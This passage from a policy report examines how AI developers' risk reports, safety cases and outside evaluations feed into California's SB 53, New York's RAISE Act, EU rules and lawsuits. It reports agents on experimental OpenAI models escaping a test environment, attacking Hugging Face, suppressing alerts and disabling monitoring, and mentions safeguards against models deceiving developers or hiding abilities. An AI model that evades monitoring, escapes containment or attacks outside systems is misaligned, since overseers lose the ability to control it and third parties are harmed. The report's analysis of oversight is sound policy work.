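| What Anthropic redacted | nothing | most of the evidence that METR found most informative about acceleration |

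METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risk from the models that existed on 15 July was low, but considered it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* quotes METR's conclusion that the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring". A regulator could therefore have read the August report carefully, respected every stated limit, and still underestimated the acceleration.

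The evaluators mainly measured how fast Anthropic's scores grew on a combined index of benchmarks. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that the scores have grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Allowing for other uncertainties, METR estimated the overall acceleration at about twofold, with a range of 1.3 to 3. According to Rodriguez, METR attributed about 80 percent of the speed-up to AI.

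Whether a doubling crosses the threshold depends on what has to double. If the total pace counts, METR's central estimate for October reaches it. Anthropic's statement in August compared research with AI to research without it, which is a stricter test. Suppose the pace rose from one unit a year to two. If AI caused 80 percent of the increase, other causes alone would have raised the pace to 1.2, so AI multiplied it by about 1.7. With 60 percent, the factor would be only 1.4. But AI was already helping before October 2025. If it had made research 1.2 times faster in that earlier period, the factor with the 80 percent share would be about 1.9. Because the result is this sensitive to the assumptions, "plausible" is a fair description of it.

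Readers can't check the most important of those assumptions. Rodriguez notes that Anthropic redacted most of the reasoning behind the 80 percent figure. Mowshowitz, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, adds that the company redacted the analysis of bottlenecks, which would help show whether the acceleration is likely to continue. METR could publish its conclusion that it had found no significant bottlenecks, but not its full reasoning.

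The figures that did appear are hard to interpret without the rest. Employees who used Anthropic's most capable internal model estimated that it made them about 12 times as productive. That estimate could be consistent with a twofold acceleration. If AI makes 55 percent of the work 12 times faster and leaves the rest unchanged, the whole takes about half as long. The employees may also have overestimated the benefit, which would fit METR's earlier doubts about surveys. Choosing between these explanations requires knowing what else the work depends on.

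Outsiders also could not reconstruct the result from Anthropic's released products. Mowshowitz concedes that someone looking only at public models could argue that progress jumped once, with Mythos, and otherwise continued at its old rate. Adding the unreleased models shows the steady acceleration.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) quotes Anthropic's explanation that the redactions removed confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers". Sam McCandlish, the Anthropic co-founder who oversees its safety framework, defended them further in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check, but argued that a "roadmap for others to go faster" would worsen the risks METR worried about.

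That argument is reasonable. If the danger is that AI research is moving too fast, instructions for speeding it up shouldn't be published. But the secrecy is also worth a lot of money to a company preparing to sell shares, as McCandlish acknowledged when he called the material commercially sensitive. The public can't tell how much of the text was redacted for each reason.

Giving METR's evaluators more access meant that the public could check less of their reasoning. METR's terms did at least let it disclose that Anthropic had redacted material and whether METR's findings depended on it. METR takes no payment for its evaluations, although AI companies give it free access to their models, and it published a conclusion that was awkward for Anthropic. These are good reasons to give its judgement some weight, but they don't replace the evidence, especially since METR acknowledged that much of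 the redacted material had several plausible interpretations.

On 10 November, in an amended filing for its share offering, Anthropic announced that it had met the threshold. It based this on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed in current ones. The announcement did not settle whether the models of 15 July had crossed the threshold.

By the time METR published its review, the assessment of those models was also 16 weeks old, and Anthropic had since finished training two more, which METR calls Model 3 and Model 4. At twice the earlier pace, 16 weeks bring as much progress as 32 weeks used to. Faster progress is why a finding of low risk matters, but it also makes the finding go out of date sooner.

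### Safety cases as evidence for regulators

Buhl and colleagues think regulators could use safety cases to decide whether developers comply with safety requirements. The developer would write the case, an independent party would review it, and the regulator would decide. The system would count as unsafe unless the developer made a convincing argument that it is safe. This puts the burden of proof on the developer, which knows the system best. A written argument also helps a reviewer find mistakes, such as a missing step between a test result and a claim of safety.

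Safety cases also have the advantage of being flexible. A rule that requires a particular test may become useless when models change, but a developer can support a safety case with whatever methods suit the new system. This makes the regulator's job harder, because every company may submit a different kind of argument. Buhl and colleagues acknowledge that regulators still need enough expert staff to review safety cases, and that nobody yet knows how to make an adequate case for much more dangerous systems. They also acknowledge little empirical evidence that safety cases work in other industries, although most practitioners there consider them effective.

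Safety engineers object that AI researchers use the term "safety case" without adopting enough of the method. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, argue that AI safety cases concentrate on whether a finished model is safe to release. In aviation, engineers make the case for an engine from the start of its design until its retirement, and passing tests is only one part of that case. A comparable case for an AI model would cover choices about training, the developer's organisation, and what happens after release.

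They also find steps missing from the arguments themselves. In a template from researchers at the UK AI Security Institute, the claim that a system poses no risk of a new kind of cyberattack rests directly on evidence. If that evidence is that a model failed all 50 hacking exercises in a test, someone still has to argue that the exercises cover the important kinds of attack, that the testers tried hard enough to get the model to succeed, and that criminals with better tools would fail too. Without that argument, the test results give a regulator no reason to believe the claim.

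This criticism weakens one of the main arguments for using safety cases. Buhl and colleagues appeal to the experience of industries such as nuclear power and aviation. Feakins and colleagues reply that this experience supports using safety cases for AI only if developers adopt those industries' methods. Otherwise, safety cases may become what engineers call "paper safety", documents that approve a decision someone has already made.

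Some AI researchers have similar worries. Ryan Greenblatt has argued that safety cases have bad effects on how developers think, and that developers should concentrate on gathering evidence. Bowen and colleagues objected that a developer could present one compelling case and then stop testing. Feakins and colleagues answer that a proper safety case is meant to gather evidence about risk, and that established industries keep testening after release. They regard both objections as criticisms of bad safety cases, not of the method. That is a fair defence in principle, but the safety cases regulators receive from companies may have these flaws.

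The AI researchers have a partial defence. Buhl and colleagues' sketch requires a new safety case once a model has improved beyond the original allowance, so approval is not permanent. Clymer and colleagues' earlier framework focuses on release, but they noted that developers could adapt it to decide whether to continue training. Feakins and colleagues credit the field with rigorous tests and want to build them into a longer process.

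The engineers' advice is also harder to follow for AI models than for engines. An engineer can often calculate from a design how much stress a part will bear, but AI developers are much less able to predict a model's behaviour from how they trained it. In the August report, for example, Anthropic judged hidden misalignment only "somewhat unlikely" from its training processes, but "unlikely" from its assessment of the finished models. Leaving out the tests would therefore weaken a safety case, but a case built only on tests would be most vulnerable to a model that recognises them.

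## How AI laws use developers' risk documents

Until 2026, an American AI developer could publish a safety framework and then ignore it without breaking any law written for such documents. California changed this in January 2026, and New York will follow on 1 January 2027. California requires large developers to write, publish and follow their own rules. It does not set a limit on risk and compare a developer's estimate with it, as the NRC did for core damage. NRC staff used the Reactor Safety Study to reach conclusions about power plants, but a state's lawyers are more likely to use a developer's risk document as evidence against the company that wrote it.

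### The documents California requires

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), known as SB 53, applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Its strictest duties apply to developers with revenue above $500 million in the previous year. The law addresses catastrophic risk, which it defines as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in one incident. The incident must involve a model providing expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading control.

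Large developers must produce four kinds of document:

| Document | When | Who receives it |
|---|---|---|
| Safety framework | reviewed every year; material changes published with a justification within 30 days | the public |
| Transparency report on a model, which can be part of a system card | at or before release | the public |
| Summary of catastrophic risk from the developer's own use of its models | every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that the developer chooses | the state's Office of Emergency Services, in confidence |
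| Report of a critical safety incident | within 15 days of discovery | the same office, in confidence |

SB 53 requires a developer to describe in its framework how it approaches ten subjects, including thresholds for dangerous abilities, safeguards, outside evaluators and cybersecurity. The developer chooses the thresholds itself. Its transparency report must summarise its risk assessments, their results and the role of outside evaluators. The developer must describe how it manages catastrophic risk, but it doesn't have to make a safety case, which would argue that the remaining risk is acceptable.

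The Office of Emergency Services must review the incident reports, but the California Legislature told it only to set up a way to receive the summaries of internal risk and to restrict who can see them. If a developer reports that the risk from an unreleased model is low, the office does not have to agree or disagree, and the developer can continue without its approval. The office's use of the summaries need not be more than a bare mention, in the terms used for reactor studies.

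Legislators had considered a stronger bill. According to a California State Assembly analysis, the changes cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million and removed assessments of internal use from the public disclosure requirements. The second change keeps assessments of unreleased models confidential, and in Anthropic's case, outsiders needed to know about those models to see how steadily its research was accelerating.

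A large developer faces a penalty of up to $1 million per violation, depending on severity, if it fails to publish or send a required document, fails to report an incident, makes a materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk, or fails to comply with its own framework. Only the state's attorney general can sue for the penalty. SB 53 makes an exception for statements made in good faith that were reasonable under the circumstances. The exception covers only statements, so a company that sincerely misreads its framework and leaves out a safeguard has still failed to comply, though a court might consider the violation less severe.

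### New York, Illinois and the European Union

New York's governor signed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in December 2025 and an amended version in March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The amended act closely follows California's law. Like that law, it requires large developers to write, publish and comply with a framework, according to the law firm Davis Polk. As California's does, it also prohibits false statements about catastrophic risk and about compliance with the framework, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). The amendment cut the maximum penalties by 90%, to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*.

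New York's law differs from California's mainly in who reads the documents. Morrison Foerster's *New York Enacts the RAISE Act Regulating Frontier AI Models* describes a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services that will evaluate large developers. Those developers must file disclosure statements with the office and help fund it, according to a summary by BillTrack50, a legislation-tracking service. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* also contains a section on rulemaking authority. An office with its own budget and some power to make rules could eventually press developers for better evidence, which California's emergency office has no clear mandate to do.

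Illinois has enacted a similar law, SB 315, with independent audits of large developers from 2028. An auditor with access to internal records could check whether a company ran the tests it described, which readers of a published summary cannot do. But an audit that only compares a company's conduct with its own framework would not show whether the framework was strict enough.

The European Union comes closer to requiring a safety case. Its AI Act obliges companies to assess and reduce the systemic risks of their most capable general-purpose models. They can show compliance by following a voluntary Code of Practice. A company that signs the Code's safety and security chapter must write a framework and, before it puts a model on the market, a report on that model. The company sends both to the European Commission's AI Office, which supervises these models. In the model report, it must justify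 why the remaining systemic risks are acceptable and describe foreseeable conditions under which that justification would no longer hold.

A signatory therefore can't leave the question of acceptable risk to society, as Rasmussen's team did. The Code also requires it to state the limits of its argument. The possible fines are much larger than California's. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine a company up to 3 percent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, for breaching the Act or for answering a formal request with incorrect, incomplete or misleading information. For a company with a turnover of $10 billion, 3 percent is $300 million, or 300 times California's maximum for a single violation.

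OpenAI (2025) asked California to treat developers as complying with its requirements if they signed the European Code or a safety agreement with a federal agency. The enacted law lets the state accept a federal standard in place of its own only for incident reporting, and only if the federal standard is substantially equivalent or stricter. Signing the European Code doesn't release a developer from any duty in California.

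Congress has not enacted a comparable law, though several pending bills would create a federal regulator for frontier AI. A federal law could preempt SB 53.

### How wording can narrow a duty

A liability disclaimer does not protect a developer from penalties under SB 53, because the state's right to collect them does not depend on any promise the developer made to its readers. Calling a framework a plan rather than a commitment probably doesn't help either, because the duty to comply with the framework comes from the statute.

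Conditions written into the framework are much more effective. A company that promises to monitor every model that can carry out cyberattacks must do so. If it promises to monitor only those that can also work alone for a week, it can release one that works alone for just three days, leave it unmonitored, and still comply. Anyone who knows only that the company has a monitoring policy could easily miss the difference.

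Statements of uncertainty, by contrast, can make a company's claim of low risk less misleading, and they help to show that the company made the claim in good faith. This is desirable, provided that readers see the uncertainty next to the claim and not many pages later. Such statements don't excuse a company from any safeguard it has promised.

Developers may also redact published documents to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. They must describe what kind of material they removed and why, as far as those concerns permit, and keep the full text for five years. A redaction limits what the public can check, but the removed text should still exist if the attorney general asks a court for it.

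### The complaint about GPT-5.3-Codex

The first public dispute over compliance with SB 53 was about a condition of this kind. In February 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model, and rated it "high" for cybersecurity risk under its safety framework, the first of its models to get that rating. Nolan (2026) reports in *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law* that the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused the company of leaving out safeguards that the framework required for such a model. The safeguards are meant to stop a model from deceiving its developers, sabotaging safety research or hiding its abilities.

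OpenAI replied that the safeguards were necessary only if a model with high cybersecurity risk could also operate independently for long periods, and that GPT-5.3-Codex could not. It conceded that the framework's wording was ambiguous. It had included a statement in the system card published with the model to clarify what it meant.

The Midas Project argued that OpenAI should have clarified the rule before the release. It also doubted the claim about the model's autonomy, since an earlier, weaker OpenAI model had already led the benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously. OpenAI acknowledged that it had no definitive way to measure long-range autonomy and relied on substitute tests and its own experts' judgement.

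SB 53 allows a company to weaken its framework, so OpenAI could have added the condition openly by publishing the new version with a justification within 30 days. Tyler Johnston, founder of the Midas Project, made a similar point, saying that the law sets a low floor, under which a company may choose and change its own plan but may not violate it or lie about it. The dispute is therefore about whether the system card's statement explained a condition already in the framework or added a new one.

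OpenAI's position would be stronger if it had published the narrower reading earlier. A company's clarification of its own duty deserves little weight when it comes just as the duty would begin to constrain the company. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, thought the original wording wasn't ambiguous. But a court can only enforce what the framework says. If the framework allows both readings, OpenAI could argue that it never promised the safeguards for this model.

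The good-faith exception would help OpenAI against a charge that it had made a misleading statement about its compliance, but not against the separate charge that it had failed to comply. The dispute shows how a complainant can use a framework but not how the state will interpret one, because the attorney general's office told Nolan that it could not confirm or deny any investigation.

### California's suit against OpenAI

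On 16 November 2026, California sued OpenAI over a different matter. In July, agents running on experimental OpenAI models had escaped from a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. In his *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* (2026), Attorney General Rob Bonta states that the attack lasted about two and a half days and involved hundreds of agents. He alleges that OpenAI assured the public that it monitored its models closely and tested them in secure environments, while failing to follow its own internal policies.

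Bonta treats OpenAI's assurances about safety as misleading and its later disclosures as admissions. The Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) gives two examples of these disclosures. In October OpenAI reported that some of its agents had suppressed alerts and disabled monitoring. A month later, it published research which found that models become harder to supervise as they become more capable. The state now uses both disclosures to argue that OpenAI was developing dangerous models without adequate control.

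OpenAI also told Bonta's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. According to NPR's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026), that is more than OpenAI had disclosed publicly. International Business Times UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026) notes that nobody had separately confirmed these incidents as cyberattacks, so the figure doesn't mean there were 80 attacks like the one on Hugging Face.

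Many of these cases may not have been reportable under SB 53. A loss of control counts as a critical safety incident only if it causes death or bodily injury. A model deceiving its developer to get around monitoring is a separate category, but the deception must also materially increase catastrophic risk. In August, OpenAI asked California to broaden the law by requiring monitoring, during training and testing, for conduct that could get past another organisation's security and expose its confidential information, according to Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*.

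The state's two claims rest on older laws, an unfair competition law that covers unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices and a public nuisance law. Bonta is asking for $2,500 per violation from each defendant, so the total depends on how a court counts violations. Counting 80 incidents would make the penalty $200,000 per defendant, below the $1 million maximum in SB 53, while counting a million people who had each received a misleading assurance would make it $2.5 billion. A developer's greatest legal exposure may therefore come from a general consumer law that has no provisions on risk documents.

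OpenAI disputes the state's account. Its spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, said that the suit appears to single out the company over a problem that every major AI lab has identified, and that OpenAI has published detailed technical and independent reports since the attack. The Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026) adds that OpenAI had called the attack a "warning shot" and promised better safeguards. These are reasonable points about what the company did after July, but they don't address the allegation that it misled people before then.

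The state is also dissatisfied with OpenAI's response to its subpoenas. According to CyberScoop's *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree* (2026), the state described the response as public information, "self-serving blog posts" and a few dozen redacted communications. Much of the state's evidence came from voluntary disclosure, but the state does not accept such disclosure as a substitute for answering its questions.

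### Suits that quote the companies' warnings

Florida sued OpenAI in June 2026, accusing it of misrepresenting how safe ChatGPT was. The state cites an account of the company's testing of GPT-4o, an earlier model. According to Fox Business' *5 most explosive claims from Florida's lawsuit against OpenAI, Sam Altman*, the team that assessed catastrophic risks later admitted that its testing had been "squeezed" and was "not the best way to do it". Such an admission is useful to a court because it concerns the quality of the evidence. A system card could report every test result accurately and still give too favourable a picture if the testers had only a week.

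Nonprofits including Public Citizen went further on 12 November and sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division. They want a court to bar the companies from developing or deploying any system more capable than the best each already has. The Hindustan Times' *Nonprofit groups sue OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and SpaceX's AI division* reports that the nonprofits cite warnings by Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Elon Musk of SpaceX that AI could destroy civilization, as well as recent cases of models escaping from test environments.

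Only the attorney general can collect penalties under SB 53, so the nonprofits rely on the unfair competition law, as Bonta does. They argue, among other things, that the companies have violated California's public policy of promoting the safe development of frontier AI. SB 53 could have influence beyond its own penalties if a court accepts it as evidence of that policy. But private plaintiffs suing under the unfair competition law have to show that they lost money or property, and a warning about a future catastrophe doesn't show such a loss.

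The warnings also do not establish how much risk is acceptable. An executive who says that AI might destroy civilization is at most estimating the danger. The nonprofits add their own judgement when they call the odds "terrifying and intolerably high" (quoted in Athrappully, 2026, *AI Labs Say Their Tech Could Kill Everyone*). They may well be right, since hardly any other business could continue while its leaders said it had a serious chance of killing everyone. But their judgement does not follow from the estimate alone. The executives could reply that they consider the risk worth taking, or that it would be greater if less careful companies took the lead. A judge who ordered a halt would have to decide how much risk is acceptable without a limit set by the legislature.

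None of these disputes depends on a safety case, but the orders that some plaintiffs want could lead to one. Eight states that sued OpenAI in October asked for an order to stop it from developing self-improving models unless it can ensure that they are aligned with human values. To satisfy such an order, OpenAI would probably have to argue, with evidence, that a particular model met the standard. Florida has asked its court to bar OpenAI from developing new models without outside oversight. As of mid-November, no court had ruled on Florida's motion or California's allegations.

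### A risk threshold that became a warning to investors

Anthropic set its threshold for AI-accelerated research to guide its own safety measures. It announced in its share filing of 10 November that it had met the threshold, and a buyer might use that information to decide whether the company's shares were worth the price.

Under the Securities Act of 1933, a company is liable to people who buy its shares if its registration filing contains a materially false statement or omits a material fact that it needed to include. The buyers generally don't have to prove that the company meant to deceive them. Under SB 53, by contrast, a false statement about catastrophic risk brings no penalty if it was reasonable and made in good faith. Anthropic therefore had a strong reason to tell investors about the threshold, even if it was unsure whether it had crossed it.

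Courts can treat a prediction as less misleading when specific warnings accompany it, although the stronger statutory protection for predictions doesn't cover initial public offerings. Anthropic qualified its statement by saying it was relying on expectations about future models. This gives investors important information about the evidence, and it also makes the statement harder to prove false.

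The nonprofits cited the same filing against Anthropic almost immediately. Athrappully reports that they used a passage warning that a catastrophic AI incident could be too costly for the entire insurance industry to underwrite. Companies normally include such passages to protect themselves from shareholders who might later complain that they weren't warned. Here the passage gave other plaintiffs a statement by the defendant that the possible damage exceeds what anyone could compensate.

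### Pressure to say less and qualify more

These cases lend some support to the fear that legal exposure will make risk documents less informative. A commenter on *What SB 53, California's new AI law, does* argues that the ban on misleading statements gives companies a reason not to discuss catastrophic risk at all, since staying silent in interviews and blog posts is safer. A company's lawyers could now cite OpenAI's disclosures about monitoring as an example of what happens to companies that publish more than they have to.

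The duty to comply with a framework creates a similar incentive, because a developer that expects to miss some of its targets can avoid penalties by setting fewer of them. A developer that promises ten safeguards and carries out nine has violated SB 53 and could owe $1 million, while one that promises three and carries out all three has complied. The list of ten required subjects limits this only partly, because a developer must address each subject but decides how much to promise.

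The opposite fear is that developers will keep claiming to be safe while using qualifications to avoid being held to those claims. The GPT-5.3-Codex dispute is the best example so far, since OpenAI had a published rule, a model that appeared to trigger it and a later statement that narrowed it. Claims that use words such as "unlikely" are also hard to prove false, and a company can revise a threshold before it restricts what the company can do. The $1 million penalty is too small to change this by itself. It is 0.2 percent of revenue for the smallest company subject to the framework duty, and 0.002 percent for a company with revenue of $50 billion.

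But the laws prohibit misleading statements as well as false ones, so a qualification doesn't automatically protect a company. Suppose a developer announces that the risk from its models is low and mentions in an appendix that it did not assess the newest one. Both statements are true, but if most customers use the newest model, the announcement could still mislead them. Bonta's case against OpenAI also concerns the overall impression the company's assurances gave, and OpenAI can't correct that impression afterward by publishing a list of incidents.

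The first fear is mostly a prediction. The state had already begun investigating OpenAI when the company published its November research on supervision, so the investigation did not silence it. The later suit may have more effect on what OpenAI publishes next. Companies that sell shares to the public, however, are also under pressure to disclose more. Both fears could come true, because a company can cut detail from its documents and keep the reassuring conclusion.

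SB 53 does make it harder to hide a danger by leaving it out of a document. Developers may not prevent or punish disclosures to the attorney general by employees who manage the risk of critical safety incidents, if those employees have reasonable cause to believe that the company's activities pose a specific and substantial catastrophic danger or that it has violated the act. Such an employee could therefore report that a worrying test result had been removed from a draft. Legislators removed contractors from this protection before passing the bill, so it doesn't cover an outside evaluator who sees the same draft while working under contract.

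## How independent AI studies and government tests enter rules

SB 53 also draws on work by people outside the AI companies. In September 2024 California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed SB 1047, a stricter bill on frontier AI. In the veto message, quoted by the California State Assembly, he objected that the bill was not informed by an "empirical trajectory analysis of AI systems and capabilities". He asked a group of scholars to study the subject, and a year later he signed SB 53. In the announcement, the Governor of California (2025) praised the scholars' report as resting on "an empirical, science-based analysis".

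There is no clear known case of officials setting aside an AI study because of its stated limits. The closest is Newsom's veto, but he rejected that bill because it lacked a study.

### From an international survey to a California statute

Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025), in *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, built directly on the 2025 edition of the International AI Safety Report, which made no policy recommendations. They took from it a list of risks and the dilemma that a government may adopt useless rules if it acts on thin evidence, but may act too late if it waits for better evidence. Because of this dilemma, they concluded that the state should favour policies that produce evidence, such as requiring companies to publish information and report incidents.

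The California Report on Frontier AI Policy includes a disclaimer that it "does not argue for or against any particular piece of legislation", and it offers eight principles for officials to consider. Legislators copied several of these almost word for word into the opening findings of SB 53. A California State Assembly analysis described the bill as seeking to implement the report's recommendations.

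Nobody broke a disclaimer along the way, because each group left the next step to someone else. But some of the content changed between the report and the statute:

| California report | SB 53 |
|---|---|
| names whistleblower protections, third-party evaluations and public information sharing as key instruments | repeats the sentence without third-party evaluations |
| lists AI-enabled hacking, biological attacks and loss of control among risks with "unclear but growing evidence" | names the same three dangers as a concern, without rating the evidence |
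| advises against using training compute alone as a threshold | defines a frontier model by training compute alone |
| considers general measures of company size mostly undesirable as thresholds | reserves the strictest duties for developers with revenue above $500 million |
| judges a threshold partly by how early, how easily and how independently someone can measure it | requires a yearly review of its definitions that considers the same three points |

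The first change matters most for anyone who wants to check a developer's claims. SB 53 does not require developers to hire outside evaluators, and its findings do not show that the scholars gave outside evaluation and whistleblower protection equal weight.

The second change is easier to defend. Legislators hedged fairly by writing that "there is concern" about these dangers. Bommasani and colleagues had also argued that policy need not wait for observed harm, since people know what a nuclear weapon would do without watching one explode. But they had reported that some experts thought the dangers were decades away while others thought they might be months away, and the findings don't mention this disagreement.

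The findings draw on the California report, and through it the International AI Safety Report, to explain why the state acted, but they impose no duties on developers. The yearly review adopts the scholars' method for judging a threshold but not their conclusions about particular thresholds.

### Biology tests and government evaluations

Test results also reached the statute through the California report. Between the report's draft in March 2025 and its final version in June, the California scholars concluded that there was more evidence that AI could help novices with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. They cited a comparison in which OpenAI's o3 model outperformed 94 percent of expert virologists, and OpenAI's statement that its models were close to being able to help novices create known biological threats. The California Legislature then found that the report's release,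 together with testimony at hearings, reflected advances in AI that could pose catastrophic risk.

Legislators were thus relying on a summary of the virology result that had little room to explain the test's limits. A model that outperforms virologists on a test would not necessarily help someone make a weapon. Elsewhere in the same report, the scholars warned that exams written for people may be a poor guide to what a model can do in practice.

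An earlier test of a different kind had a more reassuring result. *Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues, 2025) describes an exercise, published in 2024 by the research organisation RAND, in which teams played terrorists planning a biological attack. Access to a language model made little difference to how viable their plans were. The two results are compatible, because the RAND exercise used earlier models and tested planning by whole teams, while the later comparison measured a model against individual experts. Carpenter and colleagues point out that the RAND result also leaves open whether the same teams might later have found a deadlier weapon or another way to use the models.

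Government tests could help decide which results deserve trust. Bommasani and colleagues suggested that pre-release testing by the UK AI Security Institute and the US AI Safety Institute (since renamed the Center for AI Standards and Innovation) "may provide some guidance". No duty in SB 53 depends on a result from either institute.

One reason is that a developer can estimate how much computation a model will use before training begins, but nobody can test the model until it exists. A law that applied only to models that failed a government test could not easily regulate their training. Evaluators also disagree about which tests to use, and a company could dispute a bad result for months.

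The European Union's AI Act provides a clearer way for tests to influence regulation. It presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ operations, but the regulator can also consider benchmarks, evaluations and the number of users. A scientific panel can alert the regulator to a model below the threshold. If the panel based an alert mainly on an independent evaluation and the regulator then designated the model, the evaluation would come close to being the principal basis for the decision. In California, the same evaluation would not subject the developer of a model trained with 5 × 10²⁵ operations to SB 53's reporting duties.

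### How a compute threshold outlasts its caveats

Training compute, the number of calculations used to train a model, had become the usual threshold before researchers published their most careful accounts of its limits. President Biden's 2023 executive order set its threshold at 10²⁶ operations. In *Training Compute Thresholds*, Heim and Koessler (2024) discussed thresholds that American and European regulators had already chosen. They considered compute the best available way to identify models that deserve scrutiny, because compute tends to rise with a model's abilities and outsiders can verify it.

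*Training Compute Thresholds* cautions that regulators should not use compute alone to decide which safeguards a model needs. It proposes that crossing a threshold should lead to notification, testing and risk assessment, and that the results should inform the choice of safeguards. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) similarly argues that compute should not determine whether a risky activity may go ahead.

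The laws are mostly consistent with these limits. Neither California nor the EU bans a model for exceeding a compute threshold, and both leave the developer to assess the model and choose safeguards. But the threshold also determines which models no one has to examine. California has no other way to cover a dangerous model that used less compute, so it exempts such models based on this imperfect measure alone.

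This gap grows as developers learn to train models more efficiently. Suppose the computation needed to reach a given level of ability halves every year. The rate is invented, but the effect is real:

| Years after the law passes | Operations needed for the same abilities | Above California's 10²⁶? | Above the EU's 10²⁵? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 × 10²⁶ | yes | yes |
| 2 | 7.5 × 10²⁵ | no | yes |
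| 5 | 9.4 × 10²⁴ | no | no |

The newest models may still exceed both thresholds, because developers also spend more on training. Whether the older level of ability still matters depends on the danger. A model that could help make a weapon in the first year could still do so in the fifth, when a much smaller company could afford to train one like it. California's legislators acknowledged that smaller companies' models might become dangerous and that the state might then need another law.

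Bommasani and colleagues had asked for ways to change both the numbers and the measures. Under SB 53, California's Department of Technology must recommend any changes by 1 January 2027 and every year after. The Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* reports that earlier drafts would have let the attorney general update the definitions, but the final version leaves this to the legislature. If legislators do nothing, the 10²⁶ threshold stays in force whatever the department recommends. The federal government has already rescinded the executive order that used the same threshold.

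### The Joint Research Centre and the European guidelines

The European Commission can revise its guidelines without a new law, and it changed one threshold before finalising them. Orrick's *Guidelines on the Scope of the Obligation for GPAI Models* (2025) reports that the Commission's working paper had proposed 10²² operations as a sign that a model was general-purpose. The final guidelines of July 2025 used 10²³, according to CADE's *European Commission issues guidelines on obligations for general-purpose AI models*. A text-generating model trained with 5 × 10²² operations would have met the proposed criterion but does not meet the final one. A tenfold change within a few months suggests that the Commission set the number more by judging whom to regulate than by measuring where danger begins.

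The Joint Research Centre helped with these judgements. The European Commission stated in its consultation text (copy posted by Open Future, 2025) that the centre was providing scientific evidence for the guidelines. The Commission later wrote that the guidelines reflected input from the centre's pool of experts.

One of the resulting studies, by Erben, Negele and colleagues including Heim (2025), concerned compute. It is a different work with the same title, *Training Compute Thresholds*. The study proposes regular reviews to keep thresholds effective, and it carries the same notice as Vanschoren's study of benchmarks. The centre published it in October 2025, three months after the guidelines, so the Commission had drawn on the experts' advice before the public could read the study or its notice.

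A second study shows how a rule can be more definite than the science behind it. In *A Framework to Categorise Modified General-Purpose AI Models as New Models*, Pacchiardi, Burden and colleagues (2025) asked when a company that alters someone else's model has in effect made a new one. The company or a regulator can compare the two models' behaviour directly, or use a stand-in such as the amount of extra training. In an abstract of the study, the researchers describe how hard it is to set a threshold and recommend experiments to test how well the stand-ins track changes in behaviour.

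The guidelines use computing power as a stand-in for how much a modification changes a model. According to the law firm Slaughter and May, a company generally becomes the provider of a modified model if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. For a model trained with 3 × 10²⁵ operations, the threshold is 10²⁵. Another company could use only 10²² operations, a thousandth of the threshold, to stop the model refusing dangerous requests, even though this might change the model's behaviour greatly.

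The new duties began on 2 August 2025, which gave the Commission a practical reason not to wait for experiments. It also called the one-third test indicative, which leaves room for exceptions. Companies will probably treat the test as the rule anyway, because a fraction is much easier to check than a change in behaviour. The available record doesn't show how much weight the Commission gave either study.

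### A quantitative model of cyberattacks

A compute threshold says nothing about how much harm a model would do. Quantitative risk models try to estimate this, much as probabilistic risk assessment does for reactors. Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, modelled nine kinds of cyberattack, from phishing by amateurs to espionage by the most capable state hackers. For each kind, they multiplied four factors to get the expected damage per year. The numbers in this example are invented:

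| Factor | Without AI | With AI | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| groups that attempt the attack | 100 | 120 | 1.2 times |
| attempts per group per year | 20 | 25 | 1.25 times |
| chance that an attempt succeeds | 5% | 7% | 1.4 times |
| damage per successful attack | $500,000 | $600,000 | 1.2 times |
| expected damage per year | $50 million | $126 million | 2.52 times |

The expected damage more than doubles, although no factor rises by more than 40 percent. The chance of success is itself the product of the probabilities of several steps, including breaking in, running malicious software and avoiding detection. The analysts estimated the probability of each step given success in the one before.

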